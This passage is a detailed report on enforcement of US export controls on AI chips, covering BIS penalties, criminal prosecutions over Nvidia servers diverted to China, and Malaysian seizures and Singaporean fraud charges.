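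Applied Materials made 56 exports or attempted exports from Korea to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). BIS had informed the company in writing of a licence requirement in 2020, and treated the Korean arrangement as an attempt to get round the rules. Prosecutors closed their investigation without charges, but BIS still obtained the maximum penalty.

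The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a suspended three-year denial order, which it can activate if Applied Materials fails to pay or breaks the other terms. The company must conduct two internal audits of its China business and certify the results. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

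Exyte's case also involved SMIC and took place in the same period, from March 2021 to March 2022, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. Most of the difference in the payments comes from the value of the goods. But Exyte also paid less than 30% of its maximum penalty, while Applied Materials paid its full maximum. Edwards attributes part of Exyte's reduction to its disclosure.

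The Cadence figure is harder to compare because it covers both a civil and a criminal case. BIS may accept a lower civil penalty when a court also punishes the company, and under its guidelines such combined settlements have limited use as precedents. Cadence's violations went beyond the sales under an alias. Carlson notes that several customers could still download its controlled software after BIS had put them on the Entity List, because of what the settlement called "system-level gaps".

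BIS also pursues much smaller suppliers. In 2026 it settled with Coastal, the Californian brush maker that sold to SMIC, for an amount that Mondaq's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* calls relatively small.

### No known civil penalty for diverted AI chips

The three large settlements concern chipmaking machines, chip design software and equipment for building chip factories. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced a civil penalty for diverting finished AI chips.

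The thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR settled a case that more closely resembles how chip smugglers allegedly operate. BIS alleged that an affiliate had made eight shipments in 2024 to an address on the Entity List, according to Torres Trade Law. BIS had begun listing addresses without company names in June 2024 so that smugglers could not evade the list by registering a new shell company at the same office.

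Civil cases may simply be slow. BIS settled with Applied Materials about three and a half years after the last shipment, and with Exyte almost four years after the last transfer. At that pace, a settlement over the servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would come around the start of 2029. The Bosch case took only about two years from the last sales, but Bosch cooperated.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can settle a case before it files public charges, so it may already be negotiating settlements over AI chips. BIS (2026) told a House subcommittee in February that it was "stepping up enforcement actions in all areas". CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from September 2026, also reports that penalties are rising, but says the government has cut back on training and outreach for exporters. A small server reseller could therefore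 get less help avoiding honest mistakes and face larger fines for them.

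## What US criminal cases have charged and achieved

BIS does not appear to have fined anyone for diverting finished AI chips, but federal prosecutors have brought several criminal cases. A case usually starts with a complaint, in which an investigator swears to the facts behind an arrest, or an indictment, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. Both require probable cause, a much lower standard of proof than a trial jury needs to convict. Prosecutors can later replace an indictment with a superseding one, often to add a defendant. The accusations remain allegations until a defendant pleads guilty or a jury convicts, and all the convictions described below came from guilty pleas.

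### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case concerns servers made by the Californian company Supermicro. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. The Justice Department says Chang was a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, but the company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager. Prosecutors describe Sun as an outside broker and "fixer".

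The alleged scheme began around October 2023 and involved servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if the company were buying them for itself. The real customers were allegedly in China and bought through brokers. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them for China.

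The central alleged falsehood concerned the end user. Before anyone deceived an official, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records and messages to convince Liaw and Chang's colleagues at Super Micro that Company-1 would keep the machines.

According to the Justice Department, the March indictment alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that "massive quantities" went to China. The only diverted amount it specified was at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $270,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be some 1,900 servers, or fewer if many had the more expensive B200s. News reports often say that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but that figure is the total Company-1 bought.

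Each defendant faced three charges of conspiracy: to violate ECRA (up to 20 years in prison), to smuggle goods from the United States (up to five years), and to defraud the United States (up to five years). Prosecutors stress that workers in the United States assembled the $510 million of servers because the smuggling law covers only goods leaving the country.

### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's trial

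Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first. AsiaOne reports that Sun then pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Three matched the original charges, and the fourth was conspiracy to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up replica servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. Prosecutors often ask to sentence a defendant after a trial at which he will testify, so that the judge can take his testimony into account, but the schedule does not prove that Sun has agreed to testify.

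Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw is guilty, and judges normally tell jurors not to treat one defendant's plea as evidence against another. But if Sun testified, he could explain what his messages with Liaw meant. Liaw's lawyers could then argue that Sun was blaming him to get a shorter sentence.

Liaw is free on a $5 million bond, and the judge first set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On 10 June his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over evidence. The lawyer argued that the company's response could include documents useful to the defence, and the judge moved the trial to March 2027, as Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang has never appeared in court.

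### The charges against Shao

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the defendants had acted partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

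Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated the servers' shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who was buying. The Justice Department says one of these companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao, Liaw and Chang now face the same three conspiracy charges, with the same maximum sentences as in March.

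The new indictment relies heavily on private messages. The fullest account of them is in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the government's announcement and Associated Press reporting. Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun then allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed had no chance of passing the company's checks, so Super Micro did not sell to it. Prosecutors say Liaw responded by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Around 1 April Liaw allegedly thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in July asked him to order another 256 servers.

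The thank-you message shows little more than a business relationship. The alleged message about the Japanese company is much more damaging, because it suggests that Liaw knew his employer had blocked the buyer and looked for another way to supply it. But a company can refuse a customer for reasons other than export law, and prosecutors still have to convince a jury that Liaw knew the exports were illegal.

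### Replies from the companies and defendants

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, never had Megaspeed as a customer, and has never been a target of the investigation. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

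The grand jury subpoena does not contradict Super Micro's statement about not being a target. The Justice Department uses "target" to mean someone prosecutors have substantial evidence against and will probably charge, while anyone with relevant documents can receive a subpoena. The company's point about Megaspeed is weaker because, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, blocking Megaspeed as a direct buyer does not explain how servers could have left through another company. The $510 million of servers allegedly went to China about two months after the block.

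Super Micro opened an internal investigation in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The company says the investigation found no sales of controlled products to known restricted parties. That finding is compatible with the prosecution's case, in which Super Micro's books listed Company-1 as the buyer and the Chinese customers stayed hidden.

Megaspeed said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the authorities. It has also delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export control violations, according to The Straits Times. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened several customers down the chain. Lawyers for Liaw and Sun declined to comment on the latest developments. It was unclear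 on 8 December whether Shao had a lawyer.

### El Monte, Florida and Texas

Prosecutors had brought several cases over the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China before the Super Micro case, although Ehsan repeats a description of that case as the first known. In August 2025, for example, they charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, near Los Angeles, with violating ECRA. The two allegedly exported H100s and other Nvidia chips without licences between October 2022 and July 2025.

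According to the complaint, ALX bought chips from Super Micro and named a customer in Singapore on an invoice for more than $28 million. A US export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that the chips had arrived and found no such company at the address. ALX's shipments went to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money allegedly came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million. Agents then searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, on which they say they found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

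In response to the charges, Nvidia said that it sells mainly to well-known partners and that diverted products would get no service or support. Super Micro said it was committed to following export rules and would cooperate. Neither company was a defendant.

In a case made public in November 2025, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiracy, ECRA violations, smuggling and money laundering. The defendants allegedly lied about where the chips were going and used a Florida company that had "Realtor" in its name but did no real estate business. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics firm in Alabama.

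Prosecutors say 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise computers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The group allegedly received about $3.9 million from China to pay for the chips. Corvex, an AI cloud company that was about to hire Raymond, withdrew its offer and said it had no part in the alleged conduct.

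The Texas case produced the first known convictions for diverting AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods. More than $50 million from China helped pay for the chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court had scheduled his sentencing for February 2026.

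Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation, Fanyue "Tom" Gong with conspiring to smuggle and Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA. Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly obtained chips through buyers who said they were purchasing for customers in the United States or permitted countries. Prosecutors say workers then relabelled the chips under another company's name. Yuan, who headed a Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly arranged inspections of the relabelled chips and discussed a false story to get the authorities to release detained goods.

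Authorities seized more than $50 million of chips and cash in the Texas investigation. Even if all of this came from Hsu's $160 million of attempted and completed exports, it would be less than a third of their value.

President Trump announced on the same day as the Texas charges that he would allow sales of H200s to approved customers in China. The change does not legalise earlier unlicensed exports, but defence lawyers can cite it at sentencing, because it is harder for prosecutors to call a chip a grave danger to national security when the government is preparing to license it for the same country.

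### Two further cases from 2026

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. The three allegedly tried to obtain millions of dollars of controlled chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026).

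Around the start of October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers containing controlled Nvidia parts to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If that value is correct, Lui's case is almost twice the size of Hsu's.

### The cases compared

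The last column gives the latest known stage of each defendant's case. The descriptions of the goods and falsehoods are allegations unless that column shows a guilty plea.

| Case | Goods | Falsehood | Charges | Discovery or main evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Monte: Geng, Yang | H100s and other chips, including a $28 million order | Customer in Singapore | ECRA violation | Check in Singapore, payments, phones | Charged August 2025 |
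| Florida: Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | 400 A100s exported, two more exports stopped | Destination | Conspiracy, ECRA violations, smuggling, money laundering | Payments, stopped exports | Charged November 2025 |
| Texas: Hsu, Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Description of goods | Smuggling, unlawful export activities | Payments, shipping papers | **Guilty pleas**, October 2025 |
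| Texas: Gong, Yuan | Nvidia chips from the same operation | Customers and labels (Gong), planned story for officials (Yuan) | Conspiracy to smuggle (Gong), conspiracy to violate ECRA (Yuan) | Detained goods | Charged December 2025 |
| Super Micro: Sun | Servers from the $2.5 billion of purchases | End user, statements to an inspector | Four counts, including obstruction conspiracy | Cameras, messages | **Guilty plea**, October 2026; sentencing due September 2027 |
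| Super Micro: Liaw, Chang, Shao | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | End user | Three conspiracy counts each | Messages, company records | Liaw's trial due March 2027; Chang and Shao fugitives |
| Zheng, Kelly, English | Chips worth millions of dollars | — | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | — | Charged March 2026 |
| Lui | Over $300 million of servers | — | Accused of helping to smuggle | — | Arrested October 2026 |

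### The evidence behind the charges

The evidence in the El Monte, Florida and Texas cases includes payments from China. Such payments are hard to explain if the buyer is supposed to be in Singapore or Thailand, and bank records are much harder to alter afterwards than an end-user statement. But a payment shows only who paid, and a Chinese parent company might lawfully pay for equipment that its foreign subsidiary will use, if the seller has declared the real buyer and has any licence it needs.

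Messages can be evidence of what people knew. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used encrypted apps to discuss quantities, delivery addresses in China and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team. Encryption protects messages in transit, but investigators can still read them if they seize one of the phones or if a participant hands the messages over.

The warehouse camera pictures are probably the most vivid evidence in the Super Micro case, but they allegedly show Sun and another broker, not Liaw or Chang. They are strong evidence that someone tried to deceive the inspectors. Prosecutors need messages or witnesses, who could include Sun, to show who ordered the deception.

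Sellers' records also provide evidence. In El Monte, an invoice recorded the customer that ALX had named, so investigators could check whether that customer existed. In the later case, prosecutors can use the date of Super Micro's compliance hold to argue that Liaw knew from then on that Megaspeed was off limits. But Super Micro, as a cooperating seller, benefits if a jury decides that a few insiders deceived it, so defence lawyers will probably examine what other managers knew and which documents the company chose to hand over.

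No jury has yet weighed any of this evidence in the Super Micro case. Liaw's trial would test whether prosecutors can prove wilfulness against a senior executive who dealt with the buyer through other people.

### Who could be arrested

The El Monte, Florida, Texas, Super Micro and Lui cases involve 14 individual defendants. American authorities arrested or convicted 12 of them, all in the United States. Being in the country mattered more than nationality, since several of the 12 were foreign citizens. Sun, for instance, is from Taiwan, but agents arrested him in California.

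The two exceptions are Chang, who is from Taiwan, and Shao, who is believed to be in China. So Liaw is the only one of the three current defendants in the Super Micro case who is certain to face an American jury if it goes to trial. If the allegations are right, the man who financed the purchases is out of prosecutors' reach, while the broker who helped prepare the warehouse is awaiting sentencing. Prosecutors say the executives of Company-1 placed the orders and helped write the false records, but they are not named as defendants.

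### From shipment to charge

Prosecutors have moved faster than BIS did in its large civil cases, which took about three and a half to four years from the last shipment to a settlement. Hsu pleaded guilty about five months after the last exports in his case. The Florida indictment came ten months after the second completed export. Prosecutors charged Liaw, Chang and Sun about ten months after the $510 million of servers allegedly went to China, and charged Shao nine months after that.

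These intervals probably make enforcement look quicker than it is. The controls date only from October 2022, so a case that takes five years to build could not have appeared yet. The intervals are also longer when counted from the start of each alleged scheme. ALX allegedly exported chips for almost three years before the arrests, and the Super Micro scheme had allegedly run for more than two.

An open investigation did not necessarily stop shipments either. US authorities said in November that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Straits Times. The largest known diversion in the Super Micro case allegedly took place in spring 2025. It is unclear how many of those servers were for Megaspeed, or whether investigators knew about them at the time. They may have suspected the company without knowing that anyone was ordering through others.

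The court process also takes time after charges are filed. If the current dates hold, Liaw's trial will begin almost two years after the spring 2025 shipments, and the court will sentence Sun about six months later.

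## Malaysia: permits for chips in transit

The El Monte and Florida defendants allegedly sent chips to China through Malaysia. Unlike American agents, Malaysian customs officers can open crates at Kuala Lumpur airport, and since July 2025 they have had a permit rule to enforce there.

### The rule of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit from that day (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The legal text is MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), issued under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

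Section 9 of the Act always requires a permit for goods on Malaysia's Strategic Items List. Section 12, the "catch-all" provision, covers goods not on the list if the authorities have told an exporter that an item will or may be used for a "restricted activity", or if the exporter knows or has reason to believe this. The exporter must then notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment, and officials decide whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

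MITI used section 12 to close the gap for AI chips while it reviewed whether to add them to the list. A year later they were still "unlisted" goods, according to Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

The directive covers anyone who intends to export, tranship or bring the chips in transit, and MITI addressed it to freight forwarders and other intermediaries as well as exporters. Its technical thresholds copy the American ones, and it covers servers as well as individual chips.

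MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure:

1. The company compares the product's specifications with the directive's annex.
2. At least 30 days before the shipment, it emails MITI a form with the chip model, quantity, end user, final destination and carrier.
3. MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat replies by email that the shipment does or does not need a permit.
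4. If it does, the company applies for one and attaches the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

The fourth step makes the Malaysian permit depend on American law. A trader who needs a BIS licence to send a server on to China but does not have one cannot complete the Malaysian application.

The Government of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Act, defines transit broadly enough that goods can be in transit even if they never leave the aircraft. The bill exempts foreign ships and aircraft that only pass through Malaysia under international law, which matters because of the heavy traffic in the Strait of Malacca.

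The directive does not cover imports for use inside Malaysia, as the analyst Oh Ei Sun told the news agency Bernama when MITI announced it. Nobody has to notify MITI under the directive when a server arrives for a Malaysian data centre. The duty can arise only if somebody later plans to ship the server out.

### Doubt about which shipments are covered

MITI's announcement covers "all" exports, but the directive requires notice only from someone who knows or suspects that the chips are for a restricted activity. The Act defines a restricted activity as work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do such work. A Chinese company that wants H200s to train a shopping assistant does not obviously fit either part of the definition.

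The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reads the directive literally. Its *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons use does not have to give notice, but adds that MITI might insist on it anyway. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also leaves open how far MITI will pursue ordinary sales to Chinese technology companies. Both firms point out that the directive does not mention American origin, so as written it covers chips from any country.

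In its guideline, however, MITI tells companies to submit the form whenever a product meets the specifications, and does not mention suspicion. Prosecutors could also argue that every exporter was informed by the directive that these chips may be used in a restricted activity, which would satisfy section 12 without proof of what the exporter suspected. A defence lawyer would probably answer that a general notice about a type of chip does not inform an exporter about a particular shipment. No Malaysian court appears to have ruled on this question.

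Some computers in the directive's annex are already on the Strategic Items List under another heading, such as 4A003, and Baker McKenzie reminds exporters that listed goods need a permit whatever their use. If a seized server falls under one of those headings, prosecutors can bring a charge under section 9 for the missing permit without alleging any link to weapons.

### The penalties

The table compares the maximum penalties under the Strategic Trade Act with those under the Customs Act 1967, whose section 133 punishes untrue or incorrect customs declarations. The dollar figures use the October 2026 exchange rate.

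| Offence | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of section 12, Strategic Trade Act, intentionally or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, RM10 million ($2.4 million), or both | RM20 million ($4.9 million) |
| The same breach without intent or knowledge | 5 years, RM5 million ($1.2 million), or both | RM10 million ($2.4 million) |
| False information, section 40, Strategic Trade Act | 2 years, RM1 million ($240,000), or both | RM2 million ($490,000) |
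| False declaration, section 133, Customs Act | 5 years, RM500,000 ($120,000), or both | RM500,000 ($120,000) |

In the 2010 version of the Strategic Trade Act, most of these figures were minimum penalties, so a court that fined a company for knowingly moving goods without a permit had to impose at least RM20 million. Parliament turned the minimums into maximums in 2017. Yusof (2017), the official then in charge of the Act, gave international practice and foreign investment as reasons in a presentation, *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall*.

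Malaysia's maximum fines for permit offences do not rise with the value of the goods, unlike the American civil maximum. For a shipment worth RM50 million, section 12 would allow a fine of up to RM20 million for a company, a fifth of what BIS could in theory seek for a single violation.

Since June 2022, officials have been able to "compound" certain offences, letting the suspect pay a sum to avoid prosecution. According to MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022), the sum cannot exceed half the maximum fine, and the Public Prosecutor must agree in writing. Officials can compound offences involving false information and unknowing breaches of section 12, but not deliberate breaches. A company could therefore settle an unknowing breach for at most RM5 million.

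### Which law prosecutors might choose

A false declaration is easier to prove than a missing permit. If the papers describe computer components and the crate contains complete AI servers, prosecutors need the papers, the crate and the person who signed. They do not have to show how powerful the chips are, where they were going or what anyone suspected about their use. False declarations also fall under the Customs Act, which customs officers work with every day.

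The maximum fine of RM500,000 is only about 1% of the value of either shipment seized in 2026. The person who signed the declaration may be a clerk at a forwarding company who copied the description from a customer's email.

A charge under section 12 carries a much larger fine and twice the prison term if the breach was deliberate. The Act also applies to people of any nationality outside Malaysia, although Malaysia would still have to take them into custody. Under the 2010 bill, directors and managers are presumed guilty of their company's offence unless they prove that they did not know of it and took proper care to prevent it. That would help prosecutors when managers say they never inspected the goods.

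But prosecutors need the Public Prosecutor's written consent to bring such a case, and they must prove that the chips exceed the thresholds. MITI evidently finds the technical evidence a problem. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, a note on planned changes to the Act, reports that the ministry wants courts to recognise its technical officers as experts, who could testify from documents without testing the hardware. The ministry also wants clearer rules for admitting digital records. In November 2025, MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025) scheduled the amended Act for 2026 but gave no exact date.

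Prosecutors have an intermediate option in Section 40, which punishes false information in documents submitted under the Strategic Trade Act or its "related laws". These include the Customs Act, according to MDWiki's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*. The fine is higher than under the Customs Act, but the maximum prison term is two years instead of five.

The charges can support each other, because a false label suggests that the missing permit was deliberate. But the label does not show that anyone intended the chips for use in weapons, and section 12 may require proof of that intent.

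### The seizure of 72 servers in June

On 5 June 2026 customs officers inspected cargo in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips that had arrived by air from abroad. Customs valued the servers at RM52.9 million and announced the seizure on 26 June.

The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the main details to the airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad. The shipment's documents described the servers as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point. Initial inquiries suggested that the servers were bound for another Asian country, which would have required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) also reports that the servers passed through the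 zone without the necessary permits.

Customs confiscated the servers and, to assist the investigation, called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment. Zulkifli would not give further details because the inquiry was still open.

### The seizure of 30 servers in October

Officers made a similar find in the same zone on 15 October. The papers described the 30 servers, worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million), as electric components. The servers were being sent from one Asian country to another without the required permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report. The department announced the seizure on 28 October and alleged that a syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit point to avoid restrictions at the next destination.

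Aspalila Ag Tuah, by then the airport's customs director, linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the October servers at RM49.5 million and cites her statement that at least five cases involved seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October seizures come to RM102.4 million, so either the other cases were small or her total is cautious. Customs has not described the other cases or explained how it connected them all, so the syndicate remains an allegation.

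The values suggest that the two shipments held different machines. The October servers were valued at about $407,000 each, and the June ones at about $180,000. An eight-chip H200 server costs roughly $270,000, so the October machines may have had newer chips or more of them. Or customs may have taken one or both values from false invoices.

Officials have not disclosed:

- the make and model of the chips
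- the countries where the shipments started and were due to end
- the sender, the buyer and the Malaysian companies involved
- what led officers to these crates.

Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) drew attention to most of these gaps at the end of October. Malaysian officials have not named China as the destination of either shipment, though news reports often mention it because US controls are usually aimed at it.

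A Malaysian company that facilitated the October shipment was also called in for questioning. It is unclear whether this was the same company as in June. Officials have not announced an arrest, a fine or a settlement involving either shipment, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have been charged.

That is not yet a sign that the cases have failed. American prosecutors brought charges in the Florida and Super Micro cases about ten months after the shipments, and the June seizure was only six months ago. The investigation may also have widened. On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had left it again, and whether those shipments had complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).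 The authorities are separately looking into the companies Megaspeed and Speedmatrix.

### A seizure without a conviction

The two seizures kept 102 servers from reaching their buyers. For whoever owned them, losing RM50 million of goods is a bigger loss than the largest fine a company could face under section 12.

Malaysia may be able to keep the servers without convicting anyone. Under the 2010 bill, if there is no prosecution, officials hold seized goods for one calendar month and then treat them as forfeited unless somebody claims them in writing. A claim goes to the Sessions Court, which summons the claimant and the person officers seized the goods from. The court orders forfeiture if it finds that somebody committed an offence with the goods, and can otherwise release them.

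Under this procedure, anyone who wants the servers back has to give a name and appear in court, which is much riskier for a smuggler than for an honest owner, such as a leasing company that a customer deceived. If customs used this procedure for the October servers and received no claim, the servers became government property in mid-November. Officials have not said what happened to either shipment.

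The people behind the shipments may be harder to stop. If customs is right that one syndicate was responsible, it sent another 30 servers four months after losing 72 in June. The Malaysian companies can presumably keep trading, and since customs has not named them, a manufacturer in Taiwan cannot add them to its screening list. Malaysian investigators could give manufacturers the serial numbers so they can look up each server's first buyer, but it is not known whether the investigators have done this.

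### The free trade zone

Free zones have lighter formalities, which help smugglers as well as honest traders, and a server in transit may be there for only a few hours. MITI's guideline explicitly applies the permit rule to free zones, and it lists goods sent to a zone without a clear onward destination among its warning signs.

Officials may also learn less about the end user of goods in transit. According to Yusof, since 2017 applicants who do not own the goods have been able to support a transit or transshipment permit application with an invoice, an air waybill or similar papers instead of an end-use statement, except for special permits and 13 restricted countries. The exemption makes sense for a forwarder that has never dealt with the final buyer, but it is also easier to make those papers match a false story.

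A zone is still a good place to look for chips because the cargo has to stop there and the 2010 bill gives authorised officers access to any premises at all times for the purposes of the Act. Officers can also find other contraband. Five days after the June discovery, customs at the airport seized methamphetamine-laced vape liquid hidden in computer casings.

The permit rule lets these officers check whether MITI has received a notification for a server, which is easier than finding out where it will end up. If an advanced server is about to leave and MITI has no record of it, officers have a reason to hold the crate while they ask for an explanation. The check works only if officers recognise the server, so a smuggler can still benefit from a false description unless somebody opens the crate.

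## Singapore and Taiwan: fraud and false end-user documents

Malaysian officers can hold a server at the airport if nobody applied for a permit. Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have focused on an earlier step, when the buyer tells the manufacturer who will use the servers. Singaporean prosecutors have charged buyers with defrauding their suppliers, and Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a group that includes Nvidia and Super Micro employees with breach of trust and forgery. No court appears to have decided either case by early December 2026, so the charges are still unproven.

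Most sales to Singaporean companies needed no American licence before the November 2026 rule, and most sales to Taiwanese companies still need none. The end-user statement that manufacturers asked buyers for was therefore often the only check against servers going to a Chinese customer.

### How the Singapore case grew

The case began with an anonymous tip that servers were leaving Singapore for Malaysia, and possibly for an unknown destination beyond it. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, instead traces the case to an American inquiry into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries. That inquiry drew attention to Singapore, but the minister was in a better position to know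 why the police began investigating.

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The Singapore Police Force announced the first charges a day later in *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), and said 22 people and companies were under investigation. The men charged were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia Group, three related companies in Singapore; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the group's head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national. Police say Li controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

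The first charge sheets concerned Dell and Super Micro. According to ThePrint, police accused the men of falsely promising that the servers would go only to "the authorised ultimate consignee of end users". In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that she conspired with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user.

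In July, prosecutors added Asus as a third supplier and charged companies for the first time, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly told the three suppliers that one of the Aperia companies would use the servers. In November 2023, Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies, and that he was its employee.

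In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AsiaOne dates the charges to 13 November, while Tan dates them to 12 November. At the price of a server with eight H200s, the 917 servers would be worth about US$250 million.

| Defendant | Position at the time | Charges |
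|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
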